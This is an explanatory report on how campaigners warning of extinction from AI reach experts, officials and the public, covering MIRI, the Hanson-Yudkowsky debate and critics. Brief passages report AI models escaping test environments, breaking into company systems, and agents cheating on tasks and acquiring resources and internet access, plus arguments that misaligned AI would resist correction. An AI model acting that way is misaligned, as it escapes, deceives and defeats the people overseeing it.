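# How people who warn of extinction from AI address the public and enter politics, and whether they should debate their critics in person

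## Who the advocates are and the choices they face

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI kills all of humanity or takes permanent control of its future. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea for decades, mostly among themselves. Since 2023, researchers, writers and campaigners, called "advocates" in this report, have warned voters, legislators, churches and YouTube audiences of this risk. Their critics answer that the risk is very small, that the arguments for it are bad, or that discussing it distracts from more urgent problems. The advocates disagree with one another more about how to talk about the danger than about the danger itself.

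### The claim

The advocates argue that companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task, and that nobody yet knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making such a system pursue what its makers or users intend. They think a system that pursued something else would have a reason to stop people from correcting it and, being the better planner, would probably succeed. Humanity might then die out, or survive with no say in what happens next.

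Advocates differ widely on how likely they think extinction from AI is. MIRI (2024) wrote in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that rushing ahead "will very likely cause human extinction". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". People in the field half-jokingly use the term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. People with very different estimates can sign the same petition, but they tend to disagree about remedies, since someone at 10 per cent may settle for strict testing while someone at 90 per cent wants the work to stop.

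### The groups

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment instead. By its own account, MIRI then spent the years from about 2006 to 2012 building communities that would care about such problems. One result was the rationalists, the online community around the forum LessWrong, who were the first to write down much of the argument for AI risk. Two research programmes followed. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the second had "largely failed", and the institute now puts policy and communications ahead of research.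 Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their thesis in its title.

The Future of Life Institute has more experience collecting signatures than any other group in the movement. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, among them the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They warned of propaganda and job losses as well as the loss of control over civilisation, but no major laboratory paused.

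Three years later the Future of Life Institute was running something closer to a mass campaign. It was putting an initial six- to seven-figure sum into each state it had chosen, according to its *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026). The following month it helped publish *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The coalition drafted the text over several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to *Statement of shared principles on AI* by the institute's Hardin (2026).

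The Center for AI Safety does technical and policy research and has a lobbying arm. It wrote the other open letter of 2023, a single 22-word sentence published on 30 May. The signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of scientists and public figures. Because the letter was brief and proposed no policy, people who wanted a ban could sign it alongside people who were building AI.

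Much of the center's money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The movement supplies a large share of the funds and staff for work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation rooted in the movement and now named Coefficient Giving, gave the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024.

That figure appears in Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, a profile of Humans First, an unlikely offshoot of the center. Two people from the center incorporated the group in January 2026, and the center lent it money to start. It launched in March as a nonpartisan body with a left and a right wing. In April it became purely conservative under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organizer who helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Coefficient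 Giving is also Transformer's main funder, but the conservative Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) gives the same account of Humans First's origins. Kremer told Transformer that she had learned what effective altruism was only a couple of months earlier.

Humans First tries to persuade Republicans. In May 2026 Kremer, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies urged the president to test and approve the most powerful models before their release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). The group then helped local residents protest against data centres. In October it released an "America First AI Policy" that calls for export controls and visa restrictions, according to Gold's *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (2026).

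Two smaller organisations demand a halt more bluntly. ControlAI, a British nonprofit under Andrea Miotti, pays popular video makers to explain the danger of superintelligence. PauseAI, a volunteer network that Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023, holds street protests and calls for a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful systems until someone can show how to build them safely. Both signed the Pro-Human declaration.

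Finally, some advocates work for the AI companies, or did until recently. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer at Anthropic, left in 2022 and started Palisade Research, which studies how AI can evade human control. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Hubinger, who stayed, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

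Journalists call insiders because they know the systems at first hand, but insiders also attract suspicion. Sceptics have taken the companies' talk of danger as a way to make their products seem all-powerful, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and Coxon felt obliged to deny that the warning was a "marketing stunt". Inside the movement, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticises its safety practices, sees a risk that many advocates are "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would really hurt the companies.

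### The critics

Some critics think the risk is close to zero. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, calls predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense" and gives "zero chance" to the world ending that way by 2030. He sees AI failures as an engineering problem that engineers can manage. Huang has a commercial interest in AI, but academics without one hold similar opinions. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, "most AI experts" think no science supports claims of imminent danger to the species, because the forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate the complexity of the real world. The newspaper cites no survey to support "most". Each new model weakens the objection about existing technology but doesn't affect the one about the world's complexity.

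Others object to the focus on extinction itself. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that money has split the field into camps and so undermined policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story, helped by a long cultural history of tales about intelligent machines. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who laments that the news treats people inside the industry as the experts on what it is doing. On this account, a warning from Coxon or Hubinger also advertises the brilliance of the people who make AI, whatever its author intends.

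The third source of opposition is money. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump back super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. These committees call the advocates "doomers", an informal and usually hostile label, and accuse them of slowing American progress. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser and now the founder of such a committee, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Trump has called the fear of rogue AI a hoax, according to a column in the Financial Express, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that the bigger danger is letting a single company or government control the technology.

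Industry opponents also say that regulation would favour Anthropic. The claim has some basis, because Anthropic took early investment from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who are among the most influential donors to AI safety. That doesn't show that the donors' fears are insincere. Anthropic replies that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

These camps overlap despite their quarrel. Hickok's center, ControlAI and PauseAI all signed the Pro-Human declaration. OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement in 2023, and its president, Greg Brockman, now funds Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes much of what the statement's other signatories want. Joe Allen, the conservative writer who helped conceive Humans First, never believed AI would bring collective ruin, but he found the doomers' warnings compelling enough to build a movement on.

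### Turning points

For most of its history, the argument stayed among specialists. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 widened its audience, and MIRI credits the release with shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians consider acceptable to discuss. Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom).

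Advocates could point to several incidents from the summer of 2026. AFP's *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026) reports that two models OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment, got onto the internet and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Financial Express column, OpenAI's case became public on 21 July, Anthropic reported three break-ins by its own models on 30 July, Meta disclosed one on 5 August and Google confirmed three on 18 September.

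| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias* how suddenly AI could overtake humanity |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the letter calling for a six-month pause |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 22 June 2023 | The Munk Debate in Toronto puts the existential threat from AI to a live audience's vote |
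| January 2024 | MIRI announces that policy and communications will come before research |
| 16 September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI's case opens the series of AI agent break-ins; Google's follows on 18 September |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon announces a resignation from Anthropic |
| 3 November 2026 | US midterm elections |

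### Four choices

An advocate has to decide whom to warn. For about a decade the movement's donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions, and by the Philadelphia Inquirer's account this produced a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Unlike the public, experts and officials are few, can follow a technical argument and are close to the decisions, but the public elects the officials. Advocates who address the public must also decide which part of it to address. Kremer split Humans First by party on the grounds that a movement needs the trust of its own people and that conservatives and liberals talk to their bases differently.

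Advocates must also choose what to say. Ladish tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", and finds that they want to hear more. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. The Future of Life Institute's state campaign accordingly features Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Researchers study whether hearing about such nearer harms leads people towards accepting the warning of extinction or lets them stop short of it. They use message tests, which are survey experiments that compare how people respond to different wordings or themes.

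The channel a campaigner chooses matters almost as much as the message. Campaigners can write papers, lobby, buy advertisements, march, publish a book or fund candidates. Each route reaches different people and means giving up some control. ControlAI's own videos drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, whereas a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. But the creators keep their own opinions. Hank Green, whose channel SciShow ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, still leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

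Finally, advocates and critics can choose how to engage with each other. They can debate in person, speaking live before an audience on a stage or on video, or they can answer each other in public essays or letters without time limits, as Hanson and Yudkowsky did in 2008. Audiences at stage debates often vote before and after, and the change in the share who support the motion is called the swing. Either side may decline to debate. The 2026 exchange between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the writer Scott Alexander began with one side refusing to debate. Some critics also have a reason to decline because of the motion itself. If the real disagreement is over the framing, as Ball holds, then by debating how dangerous superintelligence is, they would concede the point they wanted to contest.

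## The case for persuading experts and officials first

Until about 2023 most advocates wrote long arguments for readers who already shared many of their premises, and hoped those readers would carry the conclusions into AI laboratories, universities and governments. People in the movement call this the "inside game". MIRI spent most of its time on alignment research and on reaching people who might join in it. An international agreement to halt AI seemed so hard to achieve and enforce that MIRI put more hope in a technical solution, which depended more on a few gifted researchers than on voters.

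### The reasons for starting with experts

The argument for existential risk has many steps, and people who favour an expert audience think it fails when shortened. Even on a blog with patient readers, Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that the debate with Hanson had come too soon, because he had not yet written the posts that explained his terms. Someone who hears only the conclusion, that a machine will kill everyone, can accept or dismiss it but cannot check the reasoning. Short demands can also hide disagreement among their supporters. Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, reported that the organisers of a debate on pausing AI could find no one to defend the six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter, although many of the participants had signed it. The letter was a compromise among several positions, and people signed it to support one or another of them.

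Skilled readers also find mistakes. When Hanson posted a list of factors that let one competitor dominate the rest, Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's use of "unfriendly", which in Yudkowsky's writing describes an AI's goals, not its lead over rivals. Hanson apologised, reworded the sentence and added many of the factors Yudkowsky suggested. Such corrections are easy to make in writing, and Pinker, on the other side of the argument, also prefers writing.

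A small number of people make the decisions. According to *The invisible side of AI governance*, an essay from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, 70 per cent of the centre's work consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. The essay's author guesses that perhaps 90 per cent of the policy work inside administrations is just as hard to see. If so, outsiders can hardly judge whether the strategy works, since nobody publishes how many memos changed an official's mind.

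Finally, people who hold this view want to protect their credibility. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht thinks the field's strongest assets are the standing of its experts and most people's vague approval of AI regulation, and worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update feared that if MIRI told everyone that alignment is very hard, and the next few years brought progress, or something most people couldn't distinguish from progress, MIRI would lose too much credibility to switch to another warning. Some advocates also kept quiet for fear that publicity would speed up the race to build AI.

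### Hanson and Yudkowsky in writing

The 2008 exchange is the most thorough example of the method. Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, where they answered each other through most of November and December. Readers commented on the posts, and Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote guest posts. The posts fill much of a free book of more than 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

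Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that someone should be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, which Hanson put below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky above 10 per cent.

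Yudkowsky's argument rests on the idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that reliably hits small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Natural selection and the human brain are both examples. In both, he argued, the part that does the improving stays almost fixed while its products accumulate. Evolution produced cats without much changing how it works, and scientists invent new technology with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own source code would break this pattern.

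Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed *v*, the labourer covers a distance *x* = *vt*, which grows linearly. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, then d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, and the distance grows exponentially. Yudkowsky thought that an AI too weak to improve itself would stay where it was, while one above some threshold would improve faster and faster. In a 2013 technical report, which the book reprints, he compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron there led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same ratio and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understood thinking well enough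 to calculate the equivalent ratio for an AI.

Hanson answered with a story about an imaginary firm, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world. He asked what it would take to make an investor believe in such a plan. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team showed the mouse and hypertext to the public in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding within a few years. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that a few brilliant ones are seldom enough. He added that growth had made only three sudden, lasting jumps in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that each time the gains had spread more equally than before. He preferred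 to reason from economists' models of growth, which many specialists had tested, rather than from a new theory of optimisation that nobody had tested.

Yudkowsky and Hanson came closest to the root of their disagreement when they asked whether one AI's improvements would spread to others. Yudkowsky thought that two AIs which had each seen an apple for the first time would form concepts in effectively different languages, so an AI would find it easier to improve itself than to sell the improvement to another. Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on standards, as cars and programming languages did, after which a community that shares its improvements outruns anyone who works alone. He also doubted that one AI could take over the world even after twenty deep insights that each doubled its power, multiplying it about a million times (2²⁰).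 He saw no sign in AI research of so many insights coming so close together.

In the summary that closes the debate, Kaj Sotala records that Yudkowsky and Hanson did not reach agreement. They did narrow their dispute about the end of the world to questions that evidence could help answer, such as how many large insights into the design of minds remain to be found and how easily rivals can copy them. They also debated in person for ninety minutes in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Support for Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32 and support for Hanson's from 40 to 33. Hanson won because he lost fewer votes. He thought the result meant little, because contrarians usually win such debates.

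The written record proved more useful. In 2023 the LessWrong writer 1a3orn went back through the book and scored the predictions that could by then be checked, in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Yudkowsky had been right that Cyc, a vast hand-built database of facts that Hanson admired, would lead nowhere. Hanson had been right that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread between them. He had also put more weight on computing power, whereas Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as clever as a human's. 1a3orn put Hanson slightly ahead overall. Several readers disputed the scoring, and one pointed out that developers mostly train each new system from scratch, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. 1a3orn also could not find in the book an argument that Yudkowsky later remembered making against Hanson, that humans design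 cars without a special part of the brain for it. The central question stayed open because Yudkowsky's scenario begins with AI improving AI, and little of that had happened by 2023.

An economist who recommended the book on Econlib in 2013 sided with Hanson on the pace of change but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. The book's seven hundred pages of careful argument began from a premise that this reader wanted to dispute.

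### The forum's debate on a pause

The Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, hosted a debate series on pausing AI. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism opened it on 8 September 2023, according to EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but Alexander reported that they could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible, or whether it would help.

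Some wanted to pause just before dangerous AI arrives, because researchers learn more about alignment from advanced models than from weak ones, and only for as long as the lead over China allows. David Manheim wanted a regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve small systems quickly and examine the most powerful ones closely. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop. The main technical objection to a short pause was that computer chips would keep improving during it, so companies would then make one large jump instead of several small ones, which leave more room to find and correct faults.

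Nora Belrose opposed every version of an AI pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, she predicted that a pause would drive the least careful researchers to countries that had not joined it, and that deciding when to lift it would become a culture war in which the public understood neither side's arguments. When commenters asked about a worldwide pause, she answered that a government strong enough to enforce one might become a permanent tyranny.

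Alexander complained that most contributors "posted their manifesto and went home". The comments under Belrose's post were the exception. Gerald Monroe argued there that no such pause could hold, citing the spread of nuclear weapons, and Manheim answered with arms treaties and the bans on human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals. Manheim later wrote that Monroe had persuaded him a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, though not that it was close to impossible, and that Belrose had persuaded him most of the disagreement came from different predictions about alignment, and little of it from different values. One participant's partial change of mind is a small result for a whole debate series, but Manheim could say which arguments had moved him and how far, which the vote at Jane Street could not record.

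Holly Elmore, who had begun leading protests at Meta's San Francisco office, used her contribution to the series to attack the strategy behind it. She argued that the public in most Western countries already dislikes AI and wants to stop it, and that a movement that wants the same thing should ask voters for help.

### What the donors' money bought

The donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to put sympathetic people inside elite institutions, and some of them got results. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, safety researchers inside the leading laboratories won a significant share of computing power for alignment work. The strategy also produced results in government, including President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required some transparency from AI developers. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which hired technical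 staff from the laboratories to test models and inspired similar bodies abroad. In Europe, advocates inside the regulatory bodies championed the rules on transparency and adversarial testing that went into the EU's AI Act of 2024.

This is a lot of policy for such a small movement, but much of it proved fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its act, although the European Commission's powers to inspect general-purpose models and fine their makers took effect in August 2026. When a new president takes office, few voters will defend an executive order that officials negotiated with experts.

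People inside the companies have a similar problem. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from 2026, points out that most of the best safety practices are basic ideas that were available from the start, and that companies under competitive pressure do not adopt them. It draws on a scale by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that runs from a strong international agreement down to roughly the present situation, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to implement safety measures. If that estimate is about right, the pipeline has produced people who know what to do but lack the power to do it. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US goes further and thinks the movement should not trust the industry at all, because every leading company is in the same race.

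### The charge of insularity

Transformer gives the harshest account of the strategy, arguing that AI safety work "excluded the public by design". In this account, the field believed that a small group of very clever people, with enough money and computing power, could save the world without asking anyone's permission. Its members talked to researchers, executives and the officials they could reach, and saw no point in explaining their ideas to people who did not draft policy. Industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals filled the space this left. Alex McCoy, who then led the left wing of Humans First, predicted that Congress would legislate on AI regardless, and that the constituencies that organised would shape the law.

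Some insiders agree. In a survey about two years earlier, 17 prominent AI safety experts described the mistakes they thought their community was making, and they complained most about overly theoretical argument and insularity. Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, answered that outsiders cannot easily trust a group's stated motives when it behaves just as a group seeking power would. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people very worried about climate change. Seventeen people are too few to measure opinion in the field, but they had little reason to exaggerate its faults. Another weakness is that few women work in AI safety, particularly in technical roles, even though women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men in a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation.

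MIRI's experience is also evidence against the low opinion of the public that partly motivated the strategy. When *TIME* published Yudkowsky's essay in 2023, many non-specialists' first reactions were more reasonable than the institute had expected, and this was one of its reasons for turning to the public. This criticism of the strategy fits the years after ChatGPT better than the years before it, when few people outside the field wanted to hear the argument.

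The best argument for persuading experts first is that they hold advocates to a higher standard than any other audience does. MIRI's 2024 update, which announced its change in strategy, includes a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, one of its researchers. She thought the field needed technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the laboratories more than it needed philosophical arguments for the public. She also expected more from a research consensus on the risks than from any substantial regulation in the following one to three years. Another commenter on the update thought that MIRI should keep saying alignment is very hard, since it believes so, and that people should trust MIRI less on other subjects if this turns out to be wrong. That loss of trust works best as a penalty among readers who remember what MIRI wrote and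 can tell whether it came true. They are mostly specialists, and many accepted the premises long ago, so they check the later steps of the argument much harder than the first.

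## Two ways to warn the public: the full claim or nearer harms

Advocates who speak to the public can say exactly what they fear or start with something people already worry about. MIRI says outright that superintelligence will kill everyone unless governments stop companies from building it. Other campaigners begin with lost jobs, harm to children or the data centre behind the local school, and hope some of the people they win over will come to worry about extinction too. Both camps think years of quiet work with experts and officials achieved too little.

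### MIRI's refusal to soften the message

MIRI's communications manager explained the institute's approach in the post *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. MIRI wants to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, because it thinks nothing less will prevent extinction. It still wants humanity to build smarter-than-human AI once someone knows how to do so safely, and would consider it a tragedy if nobody ever did. In the meantime, it asks governments and laboratories to prepare an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power and procedures that would let them halt dangerous work quickly if they later decided to.

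MIRI's blunt tone follows from its goal. Politicians form coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI expects that process to weaken a safety law until it protects nobody. It therefore needs legislators who really believe that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. A group that only wants companies to publish safety reports does not need legislators to believe this, because they can vote for such a requirement without believing anything about extinction.

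Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay well inside the Overton window and protect MIRI's credibility by not sounding weird. MIRI refused for three reasons. Many other organisations already took the pragmatic line, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so hardly anyone was making the candid case. MIRI also thought that audiences were numb to political talk and noticed when someone was manipulating them. Its main reason was that it was asking for something so drastic that it thought only the full message could move anyone to do it. It expected some people to discount what it said or stop inviting it, but hoped that a reputation for candour would outweigh this in the end.

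MIRI offered no measurements to support these political judgements. It admitted that it could hardly tell how well op-eds, podcasts and interviews worked, so it tried all of them. The argument about other organisations also holds only while those organisations carry on as they are. MIRI can accept losing invitations partly because more diplomatic organisations still get them.

MIRI most wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. It thought that talking only to them would be expensive and probably insufficient, since some lack the background to check what they are told. It therefore also aimed at their advisers, particularly those with experience in national security. It did not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. It also wanted to reach the general public, because elected officials want to please their constituents. MIRI planned to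 write mostly introductory material, but also some for very technical readers, because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

MIRI divided its output into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content, such as books, articles and the website, stays useful for years, while wave content follows the news and appears mostly on social media and in interviews. MIRI imagined someone who first hears of the danger on a talk show, looks it up, reads a book, and then subscribes to a newsletter that keeps reminding them of the subject. It found gaps almost everywhere along this path and decided to work on rock content first, with a new website, a short book for general readers, and an online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out.

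MIRI also said it would leave protests and grass-roots organising to others because the work did not suit it, though some of its staff went to protests as individuals. It decided against building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities because it thought that by the time anyone could show the abilities that worried it most, it would be too late. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, since his time and energy were already a bottleneck, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

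### From the *TIME* article to the book

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky sounded as if he had given up. He announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity, he said, was obviously not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) opens with that post. A year later, Yudkowsky put the full claim to a mass audience, a year before MIRI wrote down its strategy.

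By March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky was asking the readers of *TIME* to prevent human extinction from AI. He had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter because he thought it understated the danger and that a six-month pause was far too short. If somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected every human being and all other life on Earth to die shortly afterwards. He argued that researchers can learn from failure in most sciences, but would not get a second attempt if they misaligned a machine much smarter than themselves. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs and a cap on the computing power anyone could use, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* lists that demand among those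 that made him one of the most controversial figures in the field, and people still argue about whether it invites violence.

The book MIRI had planned came out on 16 September 2025. In one much-quoted sentence, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They added that they meant this literally.

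*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's free introduction, argues for that sentence in four steps. The first is that AI will not stop at human level. In Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. The second is that a system far more capable than people is very likely to pursue goals, and the third is that these are very likely to be the wrong ones. The book describes AIs as "grown, not crafted" because developers train them on data and do not write their aims themselves. The fourth step is that building something superintelligent with the wrong goals would be lethal. Bensinger explained the third step more briefly in the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026), saying that developers know what data they put in but have very little ability to understand or control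 what the AI is after.

In *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander read the book as a bet that the public is sick of language tested on focus groups and might turn against AI if somebody made the case plainly. The book has three sections: the basic case, an invented story of how the disaster might unfold, offered only as an example, and proposals for what to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book sold well. According to MIRI (2025), the post that opened its first fundraiser in six years, the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list and the two men's interviews drew millions of views. Its endorsers included people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. MIRI also collected endorsements from the national security world, which it had hoped to reach. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was on course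 to cause extinction, but he granted that this might be a failure of his imagination and thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. MIRI had thought people unlikely to take the remedy seriously without accepting the extinction claim, but at least one reader of the kind it wanted did.

MIRI called journalists' reactions to the book polarised. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argued that the only question worth a reviewer's time about such a book is whether its claim is correct. Clara Collier thought the case was weak. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, she complained of examples that do not quite make sense and premises that are never fully explained. Her main charge was that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares can change his mind in the light of new evidence, a skill Yudkowsky built his reputation partly on teaching.

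It is hard to say what the book achieved. MIRI reported that newspapers now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, that strangers and friends knew more about it, and that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. It also said it was too early to judge with confidence. People who agree to meet MIRI are likelier than most to be sympathetic. MIRI hoped to hire someone in 2026 to measure which arguments work. A MIRI employee who answered questions about the fundraiser admitted that the new plans had little history to go on, apart from the book.

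For 2026 MIRI planned to produce less new material, use what it had to support others warning their own audiences, and respond faster to the news. The host of the show *Doom Debates*, who has no formal tie to MIRI, had asked for something of the kind in the comments on *Communications in Hard Mode*, a post by a new MIRI employee, because he wanted to be sure he was working toward the same goals. MIRI budgeted about $3.2 million of roughly $8 million for outreach. The fundraiser brought in just over $1.8 million against a target of $6 million, though it secured all the matching money on offer. The book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

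In June 2026 MIRI started a news channel, AI StopWatch. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) also pointed readers to a sample treaty meant to show that governments could carry out a worldwide halt. MIRI's governance team had compared possible futures and judged a halt to be the only one without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

### The first anniversary and the Coxon letter

On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *One Year Closer* and gave away 1,000 electronic copies. The post mentions that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January, then recounts the year's events in AI. It reports that Anthropic found its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, and that agents got loose inside OpenAI in May, well before the July break-ins. It also reports that over the summer, swarms of agents worked together to cheat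 on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

Jacob Coxon's resignation post of 8 September reached more people than any other warning that month. It had more than 150 million views within days, according to the Los Angeles Times, which also wrote that Yudkowsky had tried for years to publicise the danger "with little luck". Yudkowsky welcomed the post warmly and named the date Coxon Day. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #185* that people had already begun to admit that they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon led many more to do so. In the same week Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright, and Mowshowitz no longer thought it crazy that such a ban might pass.

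MIRI can fairly say that this supports its belief in plain speech, since Coxon warned of extinction rather than deepfakes. But Coxon wrote only that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger's reply gave a figure of more than 10 per cent. Both claims were weaker than the book's title. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares described "at least a 10% chance" as a slightly weaker version of his own view, and one that had gone mainstream among AI researchers. His own wording had also softened slightly. He now called death for everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome" of the race, whereas the book had said that everyone will die.

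A one in ten chance of extinction is far from a near-certainty. But describing the lower figure as "slightly weaker" makes sense if Soares cares mainly about what people do next, since that risk would be reason enough for most people to stop.

### Does near-certainty cost credibility?

MIRI's advisers had worried, reasonably, about sounding absurd. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry. The audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why people who warn of extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes technology companies' products look powerful and their ordinary harms look small.

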